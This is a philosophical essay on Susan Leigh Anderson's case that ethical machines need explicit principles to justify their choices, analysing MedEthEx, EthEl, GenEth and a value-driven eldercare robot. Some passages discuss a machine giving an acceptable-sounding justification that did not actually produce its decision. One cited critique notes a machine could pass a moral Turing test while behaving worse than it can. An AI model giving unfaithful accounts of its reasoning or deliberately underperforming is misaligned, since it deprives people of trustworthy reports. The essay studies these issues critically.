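# Susan Leigh Anderson's argument that explicit principles let machines justify their ethical choices

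## The argument as stated by 2007 and the ideas behind it

Susan Leigh Anderson is a philosopher, now professor emerita at the University of Connecticut, who specialises in applied ethics. With Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, she helped found machine ethics, the study of how to make machines themselves behave ethically towards people. The two helped organise the first international symposium on the subject in 2005, according to the author note in their *Robot Be Good* (2010), and published an anthology on it in 2011. The anthology's *General Introduction*, also by the Andersons, separates machine ethics from computer ethics, in which the human user is always responsible for preventing misuse. A machine that acts without a person steering it, as a Roomba does and an ordinary vacuum cleaner does not, needs ethical safeguards of its own.

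Anderson holds that a machine making ethically significant decisions must have explicit ethical principles, because otherwise it cannot cite them to explain and justify its actions to the people affected. She and Michael Anderson set out the argument in a 2007 *AI Magazine* article. They draw on James Moor's distinction between kinds of machine, W. D. Ross's theory of duty and John Rawls's method for finding principles.

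### Moor, Ross and Rawls

Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, described four kinds of ethical agent. An ethical impact agent simply has effects that matter ethically, like the robot jockeys that replaced boys in Qatar's camel races. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design but has no ethical principles to consult. Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) gives as examples cash machines that pay out the right amount and cockpit devices that warn pilots of the ground. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical principles and uses them to work out what to do, much as a chess program represents the board, identifies the legal moves and assesses them. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human, also has consciousness, intentionality and free will.

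Moor (2007) wrote in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* that explicit agents act "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". He thought that a neural network might acquire the necessary ethical insight through training, and that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree.

An explicit agent needs principles, and the Andersons looked for them in Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930). Ross held that people have several prima facie duties, not a single absolute one, and that each duty binds unless a stronger one overrides it in a particular case. The Andersons' *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009) illustrates the idea with a promise to clean out your elderly parents' gutters today. As you leave, a friend calls because her car has broken down and she needs a ride, and you owe her a favour. Fidelity is a reason to help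 your parents, gratitude is a reason to help your friend, and beneficence is a reason to help both.

Ross had no rule for resolving conflicts between duties and left them to intuition. This doesn't help a machine, and the Andersons thought it was unsatisfactory for people too. People may have no intuition, or conflicting ones, and they tend to stress whichever duty lets them do what suits them.

Their remedy came from Rawls, who in 1951 described a method, later called reflective equilibrium, for arriving at ethical principles. One starts from confident judgments about particular cases, generalises from them, tests the generalisation on further cases and revises it until principle and judgments agree. The Andersons used a learning program for the generalising step. They gave it dilemmas whose right answers ethicists agree on, and it produced a principle for settling conflicts between the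 duties. Their programs MedEthEx and EthEl both used a principle learned in this way. Such a principle therefore has no authority independent of the cases, and it deserves trust because it reproduces verdicts that ethicists already accept.

### The argument

The Andersons made their case for explicit principles in a few paragraphs of ordinary prose. Put in order, it runs:

1. Machines will make choices that affect people's lives, and people will question whether the machines can act ethically.
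2. To satisfy those people, a machine must be able to justify its actions with reasons they can accept.
3. Only principles that the machine represents explicitly, and follows, supply such reasons.
4. An implicit ethical agent represents no ethical principles, however well it behaves.
5. Therefore implicit ethical agents are not enough, and machines of this sort should be explicit ethical agents.

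The emphasis on justification was fairly new. Two years earlier, in *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*, Anderson had distinguished a machine whose designer follows ethical principles from one that has its own principles or learns them from examples. But she identified the second kind by its ability to judge a dilemma it had not been given before. By 2007 the Andersons held that the two kinds also differed in their ability to justify a judgment. Anderson came to think that Moor had drawn the correct distinction but missed its significance.

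Moor proposed in 2007 that the most convincing test of a robot's ethical competence would be to ask for its justifications and assess them. He treats the justifications as evidence for an evaluator, whereas Anderson wants them for the people who have to live with the machine.

The opening premises are predictions about what people will demand, and the Andersons offered no evidence for them. The argument is strongest for machines with open-ended work, and quite weak for the simple devices that Moor used to illustrate implicit agency. A bank can explain why its cash machine refused a withdrawal (the daily limit protects customers from theft, say) even though the machine itself represents no principle. The *General Introduction* suggests why designers can't always do the justifying. They can foresee everything a cash machine might do, but an eldercare robot has to weigh several ethically significant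 factors in situations that they did not all foresee. Where the designers never considered a situation, they may have no reason ready for what the machine did in it.

It is also unclear whose acceptance counts. The people who question a machine will mostly be patients, customers and relatives, while the principles come from agreement among ethicists. The Andersons seem to have assumed that other people would find principles drawn from ethicists' verdicts reasonable. Anderson has continued to give ethicists this role. She told Alkis Gounaris and George Kosteletos in *Towards Moral Machines* (2021) that applied ethicists should help to shape the principles because they have an expertise that others lack, although she had come to accept a place for public opinion on driverless cars. A patient may well reject a principle that every bioethicist endorses. The machine can then give him a reason,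 but premise 2 requires a reason that he accepts.

The 2007 article gives two other reasons for explicit principles, both of which would apply even to a machine that couldn't communicate. The first is that a machine programmed for specific situations has no guidance outside them, whereas a principle can be applied to new situations and perhaps to new domains. The second comes from the philosopher Marcello Guarini, who argued that an agent needs principles to revise its moral beliefs, for instance to pick out the morally relevant difference between two similar cases. On the Andersons' project site, Machine Ethics, the purpose of a deployed principle is to "determine and defend" the preferable action. Someone could accept that principles are good for determining what to do but doubt that they are the only way to defend it.

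### Kant, consciousness and responsibility

The Andersons supported the argument with a comparison from Kant's *Groundwork* (1785). Kant contrasted acting from duty with merely acting in accordance with it, and praised only the first. In his example, a shopkeeper charges every customer fairly because honesty is good for trade. The shopkeeper does the right thing, but not from duty. On this comparison, a machine that gives correct ethical answers with no principle behind them is in much the same position.

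The obvious objection is that a machine cannot act from duty, or for any reason, because acting for reasons requires a mind. Many philosophers hold that a moral agent must have free will and must act intentionally, which requires consciousness. Some say it must also have emotions. The philosopher Steve Torrance argued that only organic beings are genuinely sentient and that only sentient beings are subject to moral appraisal.

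Anderson's reply goes back to a paper of 1995 in which she separated being morally responsible for an action from acting responsibly or irresponsibly. To do the right thing, and to justify it by citing an acceptable principle that one is following, is one matter. To be morally responsible for it is another, and only responsibility requires intention and free will. (The reply appears in the joint article, but it is probably her work: her solo chapter *Philosophical Concerns with Machine Ethics* (2011) opens in almost the same words as that part of the article.)

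She had written in her 2005 paper that an agent is responsible for an action only if it intended the action and could, in some sense, have done otherwise. Both conditions are difficult to establish for a machine. Her example was Andrew, the robot hero of Isaac Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man", who must obey three built-in laws. If Andrew obeyed only because of his programming, Anderson wrote, we would not be inclined to hold him responsible. He persuades the reader otherwise by finding creative ways to obey. But the reply to the objection requires only that a robot may do the right thing, even if it obeys only because of its programming. Moor answered the objection similarly, pointing out that a chess program plays chess without consciousness or free will.

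This reply seems right as far as it goes, but it is hard to reconcile with the appeal to Kant. The Andersons described acting from duty as *consciously* following an ethical principle, then argued that a machine doesn't need consciousness to do what they ask of it. Praise is also a problem, because we give it to agents we hold responsible, and the reply gives up the claim that machines are responsible. No machine of the kind the Andersons had in mind could act from duty in Kant's sense.

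A weaker contrast still holds between a machine that uses a principle to compute its actions and one whose actions merely happen to agree with that principle. This is a difference in how the machines work and doesn't require an inner life. It is enough for the argument, though it doesn't draw very much on Kant.

Some critics deny that even this amounts to explicit agency. In *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) consider a machine that is given numbers for the possible outcomes and calculates which action maximises utility. They class it as an implicit ethical agent because it does no autonomous reasoning about the ethics of its choice. On their view, a person who tries to apply utilitarianism but always gets the sums wrong could still count as an explicit utilitarian. If Dyrkolbotn and colleagues are right, a machine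 that scores its actions against a list of duties and applies a rule to the scores may also be an implicit agent. For Anderson's purposes, this is mostly a dispute over a label, since the machine can still cite the rule it uses.

### Are explicit principles the only way?

The word "only" in premise 3 is the part of the argument most open to challenge. The Andersons discussed two existing approaches that made decisions without a learned principle. Neither quite refutes the premise, but one suggests that it is too strong.

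Bruce McLaren built programs that work from past cases. His Truth-Teller takes two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth and lists the reasons that apply to both, more strongly to one, or only to one. SIROCCO, his later program, takes a new dilemma in engineering ethics and retrieves earlier cases and principles that bear on it, so that a person can build an argument from them. It retrieved relevant material successfully, though not as well as an ethics review board did. McLaren deliberately designed both programs not to reach a verdict, because he regarded problem solving in ethics as ill-defined.

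Anderson correctly complained in 2005 that McLaren's advisor leaves the decision to the user, but whether a program decides is a separate question from whether its output could justify a decision. People often defend decisions by precedent. A hospital committee might point to an earlier case that everyone agrees it got right and argue that the present one is no different. A case-based program that made decisions could presumably justify them the same way, and many people would find that kind of answer easier to accept than an abstract rule.

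The Andersons can fairly respond that a precedent justifies a decision only if it resembles the present case in the respects that matter, and that saying which respects matter already involves a general claim. SIROCCO stores principles along with its cases. Truth-Teller is a purer case-based rival, but giving good reasons to tell the truth and good reasons to lie doesn't explain why one side should win. A principle for resolving conflicts adds that explanation. The defensible claim is therefore narrower than premise 3. Cases can supply acceptable reasons, but something more has to rank them. An explicit principle could do this, and an argued comparison with a close precedent might too.

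Reflective equilibrium makes it even harder to exclude cases, because the Andersons' principles derive their authority from them. The Andersons later gave cases a formal role in an approach that *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* calls case-supported principle-based behavior.

Guarini's system was a simple recurrent neural network. He trained it on examples of killing and of allowing someone to die, which differed in motives and consequences and were each labelled acceptable or unacceptable. It then gave plausible answers to many new cases, although it contained no stated principle. The Andersons objected that it, like neural networks generally, could not generate reasoned arguments for its responses. Guarini also concluded that a network of this kind could not fully account for moral reasoning, but he based this on the need for principles in revising beliefs, not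 in justifying actions to others.

His network therefore seems to support premise 3, because it gives a verdict without a reason. But an engineer could study the network's verdicts, write down a principle that fits them all and have the machine display that principle with each answer. The user would then get an acceptable reason, even though the principle had played no part in producing the verdict.

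### Explanation and justification

The engineer's addition provides a justification without an explanation. An explanation is an account of what produced a decision, and it is faithful if it names the actual factors. A justification is an account of why the decision was right, or at least acceptable. If you stay to clean your parents' gutters, "I had promised" may justify your staying even if you actually stayed because you dislike driving. The dissertation *Social Anatomy of Action* (1997) makes the corresponding distinction between acting for a reason and merely having that reason when you act. A machine can also explain its conduct without justifying it, by accurately citing a terrible principle that it followed.

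The Andersons did not distinguish justification from explanation in 2007. They wrote that an explicit ethical agent can "explain" why an action is right or wrong by appealing to a principle, which is justification, and then wrote of a machine's need to "justify or explain" its judgments. The slip does little harm in the machine they had in mind, because a single principle both selects the action and serves as the reason given for it. In their reply to the objection about consciousness, they required the machine to cite a principle that is *acceptable*, which concerns justification, and that the machine *is following*, which concerns explanation.

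Anderson later stated the requirement more exactly. According to the anthology's summary of her chapter *Machine Metaethics* (2011), a machine that people are to accept as ethical must give principles that are intuitively acceptable, that it has used to calculate its behaviour, and that it expresses in understandable language. A user can judge for herself whether a principle is acceptable and whether she understands it, but it is much harder for her to find out whether the machine used it. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues raise a version of this difficulty against Moor's distinction, which they say depends on the internal logic of systems that are often too complex and opaque for an outsider to examine. The engineer's add-on to Guarini's network would give acceptable principles in plain language, but someone who saw only its answers could not tell that the network had not used those principles.

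## MedEthEx and EthEl, 2005 to 2010: what a learned principle could say

MedEthEx avoids this difficulty because it decides using only its principle. The Andersons built it with Chris Armen, a computer scientist then at Amherst College, to advise health workers on one type of dilemma. When a competent adult patient refuses the treatment a health worker recommended, the health worker can accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind.

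The program's duties come from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. Respect for autonomy favours accepting the refusal. Nonmaleficence (here, preventing harm as well as not causing it) and beneficence (improving the patient's life) favour trying again if the treatment would help. The book's fourth principle, justice, doesn't apply to this dilemma. Each action gets a score on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction.

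The autonomy scores depend on how the patient reached his decision. The decision is fully autonomous only if he understands his situation and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of internal constraints, such as pain or irrational fear. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the decision is fully autonomous and +1 if it isn't. Trying again to change his mind scores only −1 in both cases, because it doesn't involve treating him by force.

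### Four cases and a principle

In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) trained MedEthEx on four refusals. Each column lists the score for accepting the refusal before the score for trying again.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Right answer | Autonomy | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-standing religious beliefs | Accept | +2 / −1 | −2 / +2 | −2 / +2 |
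| Medicine to ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about its safety | Accept | +1 / −1 | 0 / 0 | −1 / +1 |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | Try again | +1 / −1 | −1 / +1 | −1 / +1 |
| Safe surgery to remove a large growth on his face, because he is depressed and resigned to being an outcast | Try again | +1 / −1 | 0 / 0 | −2 / +2 |

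The program used inductive logic programming (ILP), a machine-learning method that derives logical rules from positive and negative examples. It learned a relation called "supersedes", in which one action supersedes another when it is ethically preferable. Each case supplied a positive example, such as "accepting supersedes trying again", and swapping the two actions gave a negative one. The program started from the hypothesis that every action supersedes every other. It then added and tightened clauses until they covered all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

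Each clause sets lower bounds on the duty differentials, which measure how much more or less the first action satisfies a duty than the second does. In the religious case, accepting scores 3 higher on autonomy and 4 lower on each of the other two duties. To cover this case, the program produced a clause that is true whenever an action scores at least 3 higher on autonomy, regardless of the other duties.

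The virus patient's refusal doesn't satisfy that clause. It rests on false rumours, so autonomy favours accepting it by only 2. Simply lowering the bound to 2 would also tell the doctor to accept the cancer patient's refusal, which is the wrong answer. The program therefore needed a separate clause that limits how far an action may fall behind on harm and benefit. With the clauses for the other two cases, the whole principle is that one action supersedes another if any of these is true of the differentials:

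- autonomy is at least 3;
- autonomy is at least −1, nonmaleficence at least −1 and beneficence at least −3;
- autonomy is at least −2 and nonmaleficence at least 1;
- autonomy is at least −2 and beneficence at least 3.

In English, a health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would violate nonmaleficence at all or severely violate beneficence. The autonomy condition comes from the bound of −2, because trying again scores 2 lower on autonomy than accepting the refusal when the refusal is not fully autonomous, and 3 lower when it is. If the man with the deadly infection had refused the antibiotic out of irrational fear rather than religious belief, trying again would score only 2 lower, and the doctor should try again.

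Adding up the scores would give the wrong answer in the religious case, where trying again totals +3 and accepting totals −2. Weighting the duties doesn't work either, because autonomy would have to weigh more than four-thirds as much as the other two duties combined to get the religious case right, but less than the two combined to get the cancer case right. Anderson and colleagues chose ILP partly because it could express relationships that weights could not.

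The dilemma has 18 possible versions, because there are two levels of autonomy, three levels of harm at stake and three levels of benefit. The principle gave the right answer in all 14 versions that the program had not trained on.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because in 12 of the 14 versions the right action has at least as much in its favour on every duty as the right action had in one of the training cases. For example, if a doctor should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will probably kill the patient, she should obviously accept one that will harm him less. The program had to go beyond such comparisons in only two versions, where the refusal is not fully autonomous and the treatment would prevent harm but bring no other benefit.

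### The justification in a test case

A health worker using MedEthEx answers questions about her patient, and the program converts her answers into scores using what ethicists have told its designers about each duty. It then gives advice and a justification.

One of the 14 untrained versions appears in the Andersons' 2009 essay. A patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. The antibiotic would probably prevent complications, which are not likely to be severe. He understands the consequences of refusing it. Accepting his refusal scores +2 on autonomy, −1 on nonmaleficence and −1 on beneficence, while trying again to change his mind scores −1, +1 and +1. Autonomy favours accepting by 3, and the other two duties each favour trying again by 2. The clause that concerns only autonomy is satisfied, which decides the case in favour of accepting.

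In plain words, the health worker could get a justification like this: "Accept the patient's decision, because he understands what he is refusing and is acting on his own settled beliefs. When a refusal is fully autonomous, respecting the patient's autonomy takes priority over preventing harm to him or doing him good."

Most health workers would probably find this explanation acceptable, and they could repeat it to a colleague or to the patient's family. It is also faithful, since the advice was based on the patient's autonomy. Adding that the complications are unlikely to be severe would be natural but would make the explanation unfaithful, because harm is not part of the clause. MedEthEx would give the same advice if the patient were likely to die.

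So even a small program with an explicit principle can give a reason that sounds right but did not produce its answer. MedEthEx computes with the inequalities, and a person has to translate them into English carefully enough that the two match.

### EthEl and the Nao robot

MedEthEx only advises, and a human decides whether to take the advice. *ETHEL* (Anderson and Anderson, 2008), presented at a symposium on AI in eldercare, describes EthEl, a system that acts on its own conclusions. It reminds a patient to take medication and decides when a refusal is serious enough to notify an overseer, who would usually be a doctor.

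The overseer tells EthEl when the dose is due. He also enters the greatest harm that could come from missing it and the number of hours until that harm would occur, along with the greatest benefit of taking it and the number of hours until the patient would lose that benefit. As time passes, EthEl uses these figures to raise the nonmaleficence and beneficence scores for reminding the patient and lower them for not reminding. EthEl issues a reminder once the principle favours doing so. If the patient ignores it, EthEl compares notifying the overseer with not notifying him in a similar way.

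Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dose is due at noon and that missing it would cause a harm of 2 after four hours. The patient is drowsy from another drug, so her refusal is not fully autonomous, and reminding her scores 2 lower on autonomy than not reminding her. If the scores change evenly, by 1 p.m. reminding has risen to +0.5 on nonmaleficence and not reminding has fallen to −0.5. This differential of 1 satisfies one of the clauses, so EthEl reminds her. It could tell her that she has put off the dose long enough for the delay to begin to matter.

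But the timing of this reminder depends on a bound of 1 that no ethicist chose. In the doctors' cases, the differential for harm is always 0, 2 or 4 in either direction, so a bound of 2 would have fitted all 18 versions equally well. With that bound, EthEl would have waited until 2 p.m. So although the principle can explain why the robot reminded her at all, it can't really explain why it did so at 1 p.m.

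There is also some doubt about which scores EthEl used. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* (Lucas and Comstock, 2015) reports that reminding starts at −1 on autonomy and not reminding at +2, with both at 0 on the other duties. Reminding later rises to +1 and then +2 on both nonmaleficence and beneficence. The paper describes EthEl as adding up each action's scores and choosing the larger total, which is not how the learned principle works. If the autonomy scores stay as reported, reminding is always behind by 3 on autonomy, and none of the principle's four clauses would ever favour it. Either the Andersons scored autonomy differently or EthEl followed a rule other than the learned principle.

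In 2010 the Andersons put the principle into a real robot, Nao, a small humanoid made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics. They programmed it to find a patient due for a reminder, walk over, bring the medication and talk to the patient in ordinary language. It could also email the overseer if necessary. Nao chose among only a few actions, and the learning had taken place beforehand, when the Andersons designed the software. As far as the Andersons knew, it was the first robot to use an ethical principle to decide what to do.

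*Robot Be Good*, their article on the demonstration, repeats the argument that robots must be able to justify what they do, but it does not describe Nao justifying its actions. The demonstration is evidence that a principle can guide a robot's behaviour, but not that patients accept the reasons the robot gives.

The Andersons made clear that the article's example of a robot explaining itself is imaginary. Two residents of an assisted-living facility want the television remote at the same time. The robot gives it to one of them and tells the other that this is fair, because she watched her favourite show the day before. This is a good answer, and much more like what people say to each other than a statement about duty differentials. But Nao could not have given it, because it appeals to fairness, which is not one of the three duties in the learned principle.

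The Andersons also imagined a full day for EthEl, in which the robot leaves its charger to offer residents help, fetches a nurse for someone in distress, delivers medication at ten o'clock and returns to recharge when its batteries run low. They acknowledged that this range of tasks would need a more complicated principle. Their later value-driven agent was an attempt to build such a robot.

*Robot Be Good* also restates the principle that Nao followed. In this version, a robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever not doing so would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. It omits the condition that the decision is not fully autonomous, perhaps because the Andersons were simplifying for a magazine. Taken literally, the 2010 version would require a robot to challenge the man who refuses a life-saving antibiotic on religious grounds,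 which is the opposite of the answer that MedEthEx learned from. A robot that used the original clauses but recited the magazine's version would give a false account of how it made its decision.

### Scores, verdicts and the analogy with doctors

Even when a machine cites the right principle, the principle doesn't justify the scores it is applied to, and those scores often settle the case. In one example, a patient refuses medicine for the symptoms of a virus. Anderson and colleagues counted the relief of his symptoms only as a small benefit, so the doctor should accept his refusal. Someone else might reasonably say that symptoms a doctor could have relieved are a preventable harm. If accepting the refusal scores −1 on nonmaleficence and trying again scores +1, the case has exactly the same scores as the cancer case, and the doctor should try again. The principle can't resolve this disagreement,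 because it doesn't define what counts as harm.

Several people share responsibility for the scores. An ethicist scores the training cases, a health worker answers MedEthEx's questions, and an overseer estimates harms and benefits for EthEl. A patient who asks why his refusal counted as less than fully autonomous needs an answer from one of them. MedEthEx could at least show him the health worker's answers, which would help him see where to object, but it could not justify the step from those answers to a number.

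Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, raise a more radical doubt about the autonomy scores. Their example is a patient who declines a medicine that would only make him a little more comfortable. They reconstruct the Andersons' reasoning as giving notifying the overseer a −2 on autonomy and not notifying a +2, but deny that notifying violates autonomy at all. On their view, one agent violates another's autonomy by interfering with the other's plans, and telling a supervisor about a refusal doesn't by itself stop the patient from doing anything. They looked for a justification of the Andersons' assumption in the book the Andersons relied on, by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and found only its authors' expert opinion.

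This definition of autonomy seems too narrow to cover everything patients care about, but that is not relevant here.

A patient may resent the notification whichever definition is right, and a robot that cites a score of −2 or 0 gives him no argument for sending it.

The ethicists' verdicts need defending too. In a passage of *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics* (2011) quoted by Hooker and Kim, the Andersons wrote that they relied on ethicists' intuitions for both the scores and the preferable actions. For MedEthEx, those ethicists were Buchanan, Brock and the project's own ethicist, Susan Anderson. The Andersons believed that these judgments reflected a consensus among bioethicists, but they did not survey bioethicists to check.

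Hooker and Kim argue that intuitions respond to morally irrelevant cues and that professional ethicists' intuitions are no more reliable than other people's. Their evidence for the second claim is fairly weak. As they acknowledge in a note, the review they cite compares ethicists' behaviour with their beliefs and doesn't test their intuitions directly. But even if ethicists are unusually reliable, their agreement doesn't answer the patient's question, because it gives him a reason to trust the verdict without telling him what makes it right.

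Lucas and Comstock would answer him differently. They propose a machine that looks for actions with good enough consequences for everyone's happiness, and they expect it to agree with EthEl at first. It would respect a patient's autonomy because control over one's life contributes to happiness, and would override that autonomy in the rare cases where his welfare required it. EthEl and this machine could therefore remind the same patient at the same moment and give incompatible justifications, and agreement with the ethicists' verdicts can't show which justification is correct.

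The Andersons wrote in 2009 that machines should probably not act where ethicists have reached no consensus. This is sensible for a machine that can be left switched off. It helps less with a robot already looking after a patient because, as Hooker and Kim point out, not making a choice is itself a choice. For example, if EthEl stays silent while ethicists disagree, the patient misses the dose.

Finally, the verdicts concerned doctors, and EthEl is not in a doctor's position. The Andersons argued by analogy that the same three duties are involved and that notifying the overseer corresponds to trying again. The analogy is reasonable when a patient has considered the medication and refused it, but much weaker when she has simply forgotten, since she has made no decision for the robot to challenge. Also, a doctor who tries again to persuade a patient gives her another chance to decide, whereas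 a robot that emails the doctor passes information about her to someone else.

Hooker and Kim suggest a reason that fits the robot's position better. A care home could explain its notification policy to residents and ask for their informed consent, provided they have a realistic alternative to agreeing. EthEl could then tell a resident that she agreed to this when she moved in. She might still be annoyed, but she would recognise that the reason applies to her, and it would not depend on a comparison with someone else's refusal of chemotherapy.

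## From GenEth to the value-driven agent, 2014 to 2020: citing clauses and cases

The principle in MedEthEx and EthEl covered one kind of dilemma, and the Andersons had chosen its three duties before the learning began. Their next program, GenEth, starts with no duties and works them out in a dialog with an ethicist. Anderson and Anderson (2014) demonstrated it on assisted driving, where the question is whether the car's automated control should take over when a driver is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something.

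### Building a principle in dialog

In the ethicist's first case, a driver sees an object ahead and moves into a clear lane. The car should not take control. The ethicist names three features (preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy) and scores both actions on them. GenEth infers a duty to maximise each feature. The actions differ only on autonomy, where leaving the driver in control scores 2 higher.

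GenEth then learns a principle by ILP, as MedEthEx did. For this first case, a single clause requiring an autonomy differential of at least −1 is enough.

In the second case, a driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. The car should take control, even though this scores 2 lower on autonomy. The existing clause can't cover this case, so GenEth adds another, which makes an action preferable if it scores at least 1 higher on staying in lane. A third case, a driver speeding to hospital with a passenger, introduces two more features, the speed limit and imminent harm to people.

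If the ethicist gives opposite answers to two cases with identical scores, GenEth detects a contradiction. Unless one of the answers was a mistake, she has to name a feature that distinguishes the cases or use a finer scale. This helps with justification because she must state the morally relevant difference before any machine uses it.

After six cases, GenEth had a principle on which one action is preferable to another if any of these is true of the differentials:

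- staying in lane is at least 1;
- preventing collisions is at least 1;
- preventing imminent harm is at least 1;
- keeping within the speed limit is at least 1 and preventing imminent harm is at least −1;
- staying in lane, respecting autonomy, keeping within the speed limit and preventing imminent harm are all at least −1.

Every principle in case-supported principle-based behavior (CPB), the paradigm that Anderson and Anderson set out in 2015, has this form. With *n* duties and *m* clauses, the first action is preferable if

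(Δd₁ ≥ v₁,₁ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,₁) or … or (Δd₁ ≥ v₁,ₘ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,ₘ),

where Δdᵢ is the differential on duty *i* and vᵢ,ⱼ is the lower bound for that duty in clause *j*. If a clause doesn't mention a duty, the bound is the lowest possible value, so the clause can apply however badly the action does on that duty. A system with many possible actions uses the principle to sort them and takes one from the top of the list.

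### Citing a clause and then a case

The Andersons claimed that such a system could justify an action by identifying the clause that decided the matter, tracing that clause to the consensus cases it came from, and citing those cases as analogies.

In the fifth driving case, a driver is greatly exceeding the speed limit for no apparent reason. Taking control scores −1 on autonomy and +2 on the speed limit, while leaving him in control scores +1 and −2. The differentials are therefore −2 on autonomy, +4 on the speed limit and 0 on everything else, which satisfies only the speed clause. The car could tell the driver that it took over because he was speeding and because slowing down would not endanger anyone. If he asked why that justified overriding him, it could add that ethicists agree on overriding drivers who greatly exceed the limit without an excuse.

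That second answer adds little here, because the precedent is his own case. It matters more for a driver who is only slightly over the limit. Suppose taking control scores +1 on the speed limit and leaving him in control scores −1. The speed clause is still satisfied, so the car takes over and cites the same precedent. This driver can object that the precedent concerns someone going much faster. He may well be right, and he would have found this objection harder to identify if the car had cited only the clause.

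Naming the deciding clause can also be difficult because more than one may apply. In the fourth case, a bale of hay lies ahead and a vehicle close behind will hit the car if it brakes suddenly. Taking control scores 1 higher on preventing collisions and 4 higher on preventing imminent harm, which satisfies two clauses. Anderson and Anderson link this case to the collision clause, which they say concerns damage to vehicles. The driver would presumably prefer an explanation that cites the danger to his life.

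### A fault in the driving principle

The first clause of the driving principle makes an action preferable if it is even slightly better at staying in lane, whatever else it does. Suppose a driver edges over the line to avoid a pedestrian, and automated control would hold the lane and hit her. Leaving autonomy aside, the differentials for taking control, in the order collision, lane, autonomy, speed limit and imminent harm, could be (0, 1, 0, 0, −4). This satisfies the first clause, so taking control is preferable. Reversing the comparison gives (0, −1, 0, 0, 4), which satisfies the harm clause, so leaving the driver in control is also preferable. Including the autonomy scores would not change either result, because neither clause mentions autonomy.

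The principle therefore ranks each action above the other. If the car treats them as equally good, the CPB paradigm allows it to choose either. If it hit the pedestrian, it could cite the lane clause, which would accurately explain its choice but would be a terrible justification for it.

The fault comes from the choice of cases. GenEth added the lane clause to handle a case in which a driver was weaving on an empty road, and none of the six cases involved a conflict between staying in lane and someone's safety. Tracing the clause back to its case would make this obvious.

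Anderson and Anderson acknowledged that the principle came from relatively few cases and that more would probably refine it. Adding the pedestrian case would force GenEth to change the lane clause, perhaps by adding a bound on harm. But the loosest bound that excludes a differential of −4 is −3, and staying in lane would still justify a somewhat smaller harm. The ethicist would have to think of several more cases to rule that out.

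An explicit principle makes this kind of fault much easier to find. A careful reader of the five clauses can notice it, but the same fault in a neural network might appear only when someone happened to test the right case.

### The Ethical Turing Test

The Andersons evaluated GenEth's principles with what they called an Ethical Turing Test, which compared the system's answers with those of ethicists. The test had 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. About 60% of the questions came from training cases. The five ethicists agreed with the system on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. On every question, a majority of them agreed with it.

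One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system every time. Without those answers, agreement falls to 95 out of 112, or 85%. The training questions are also weaker evidence than the others, because GenEth's principles always reproduce the answers they were trained on. Agreement on those questions supports the claim that ethicists have a consensus, but not the claim that the principles work in new cases.

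The ethicists disagreed with the system most about whether to try again to change a patient's mind, the dilemma MedEthEx addressed. The Andersons had started with medical ethics partly because they expected more consensus there, so this result is awkward. They responded that people are less likely to want a machine to handle such a sensitive question. That seems reasonable, but EthEl and Nao both relied on the principle learned from this dilemma.

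The Andersons thought that rewording the questions to bring out the ethical features would improve agreement. It probably would, but the ethicists would then see some of the system's analysis before they answered.

A bigger problem for Anderson's argument is that the test scored only verdicts. In 2007 the Andersons had also wanted to compare the principles that the machine and the ethicist used to justify their decisions. In the test they ran, an ethicist who agreed with the car for a different reason counted as a match.

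In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) object to moral Turing tests in general. They argue that a test based on imitation is vulnerable to deception and bad reasoning, and that a machine could pass it while behaving worse than it is able to. They would prefer to verify a system by designing it to make decisions from explicitly represented norms, through a transparent process that reliably predicts its behaviour.

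The complaint about imitation has less force against the Andersons' test, because the machine doesn't have to pass for a human and ethicists set the standard. But the complaint about bad reasoning applies fully. None of the eight driving questions involved a conflict between staying in lane and a person's safety, so a perfect score would not have revealed the fault in the lane clause, but reading the principle does. Arnold and Scheutz's proposal therefore suits the Andersons' systems better than the Andersons' own test did.

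### The value-driven agent

The Andersons later used CPB to control everything a robot did. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes simulated and physical versions of the robot, which the Andersons developed with Vincent Berenz of the Max Planck Institute. This value-driven agent can charge its battery, remind a patient to take medication, engage a patient who has been still for too long, warn a patient that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or go and wait for a task.

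The robot has ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as whether its battery is low and whether the patient has refused medication. A decision tree, learned from examples that the project's ethicist provided, converts these perceptions into scores for each action on seven duties. A principle with ten clauses then ranks the actions.

This robot is clearly an explicit ethical agent, but Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, wrote that the existing version "cannot provide explanations about why an action is taken". Too much of the knowledge behind its choices was informal or implicit, including how the decision tree linked perceptions to actions, which clause had ranked one action above another, and which cases had produced that clause. The Andersons had written in 2014 that a system's clauses could be traced and used to explain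 its choices, but this robot could not do this. The 2007 argument is only that explicit principles are necessary for justification, so the robot is not a counterexample, though it does show that they aren't sufficient.

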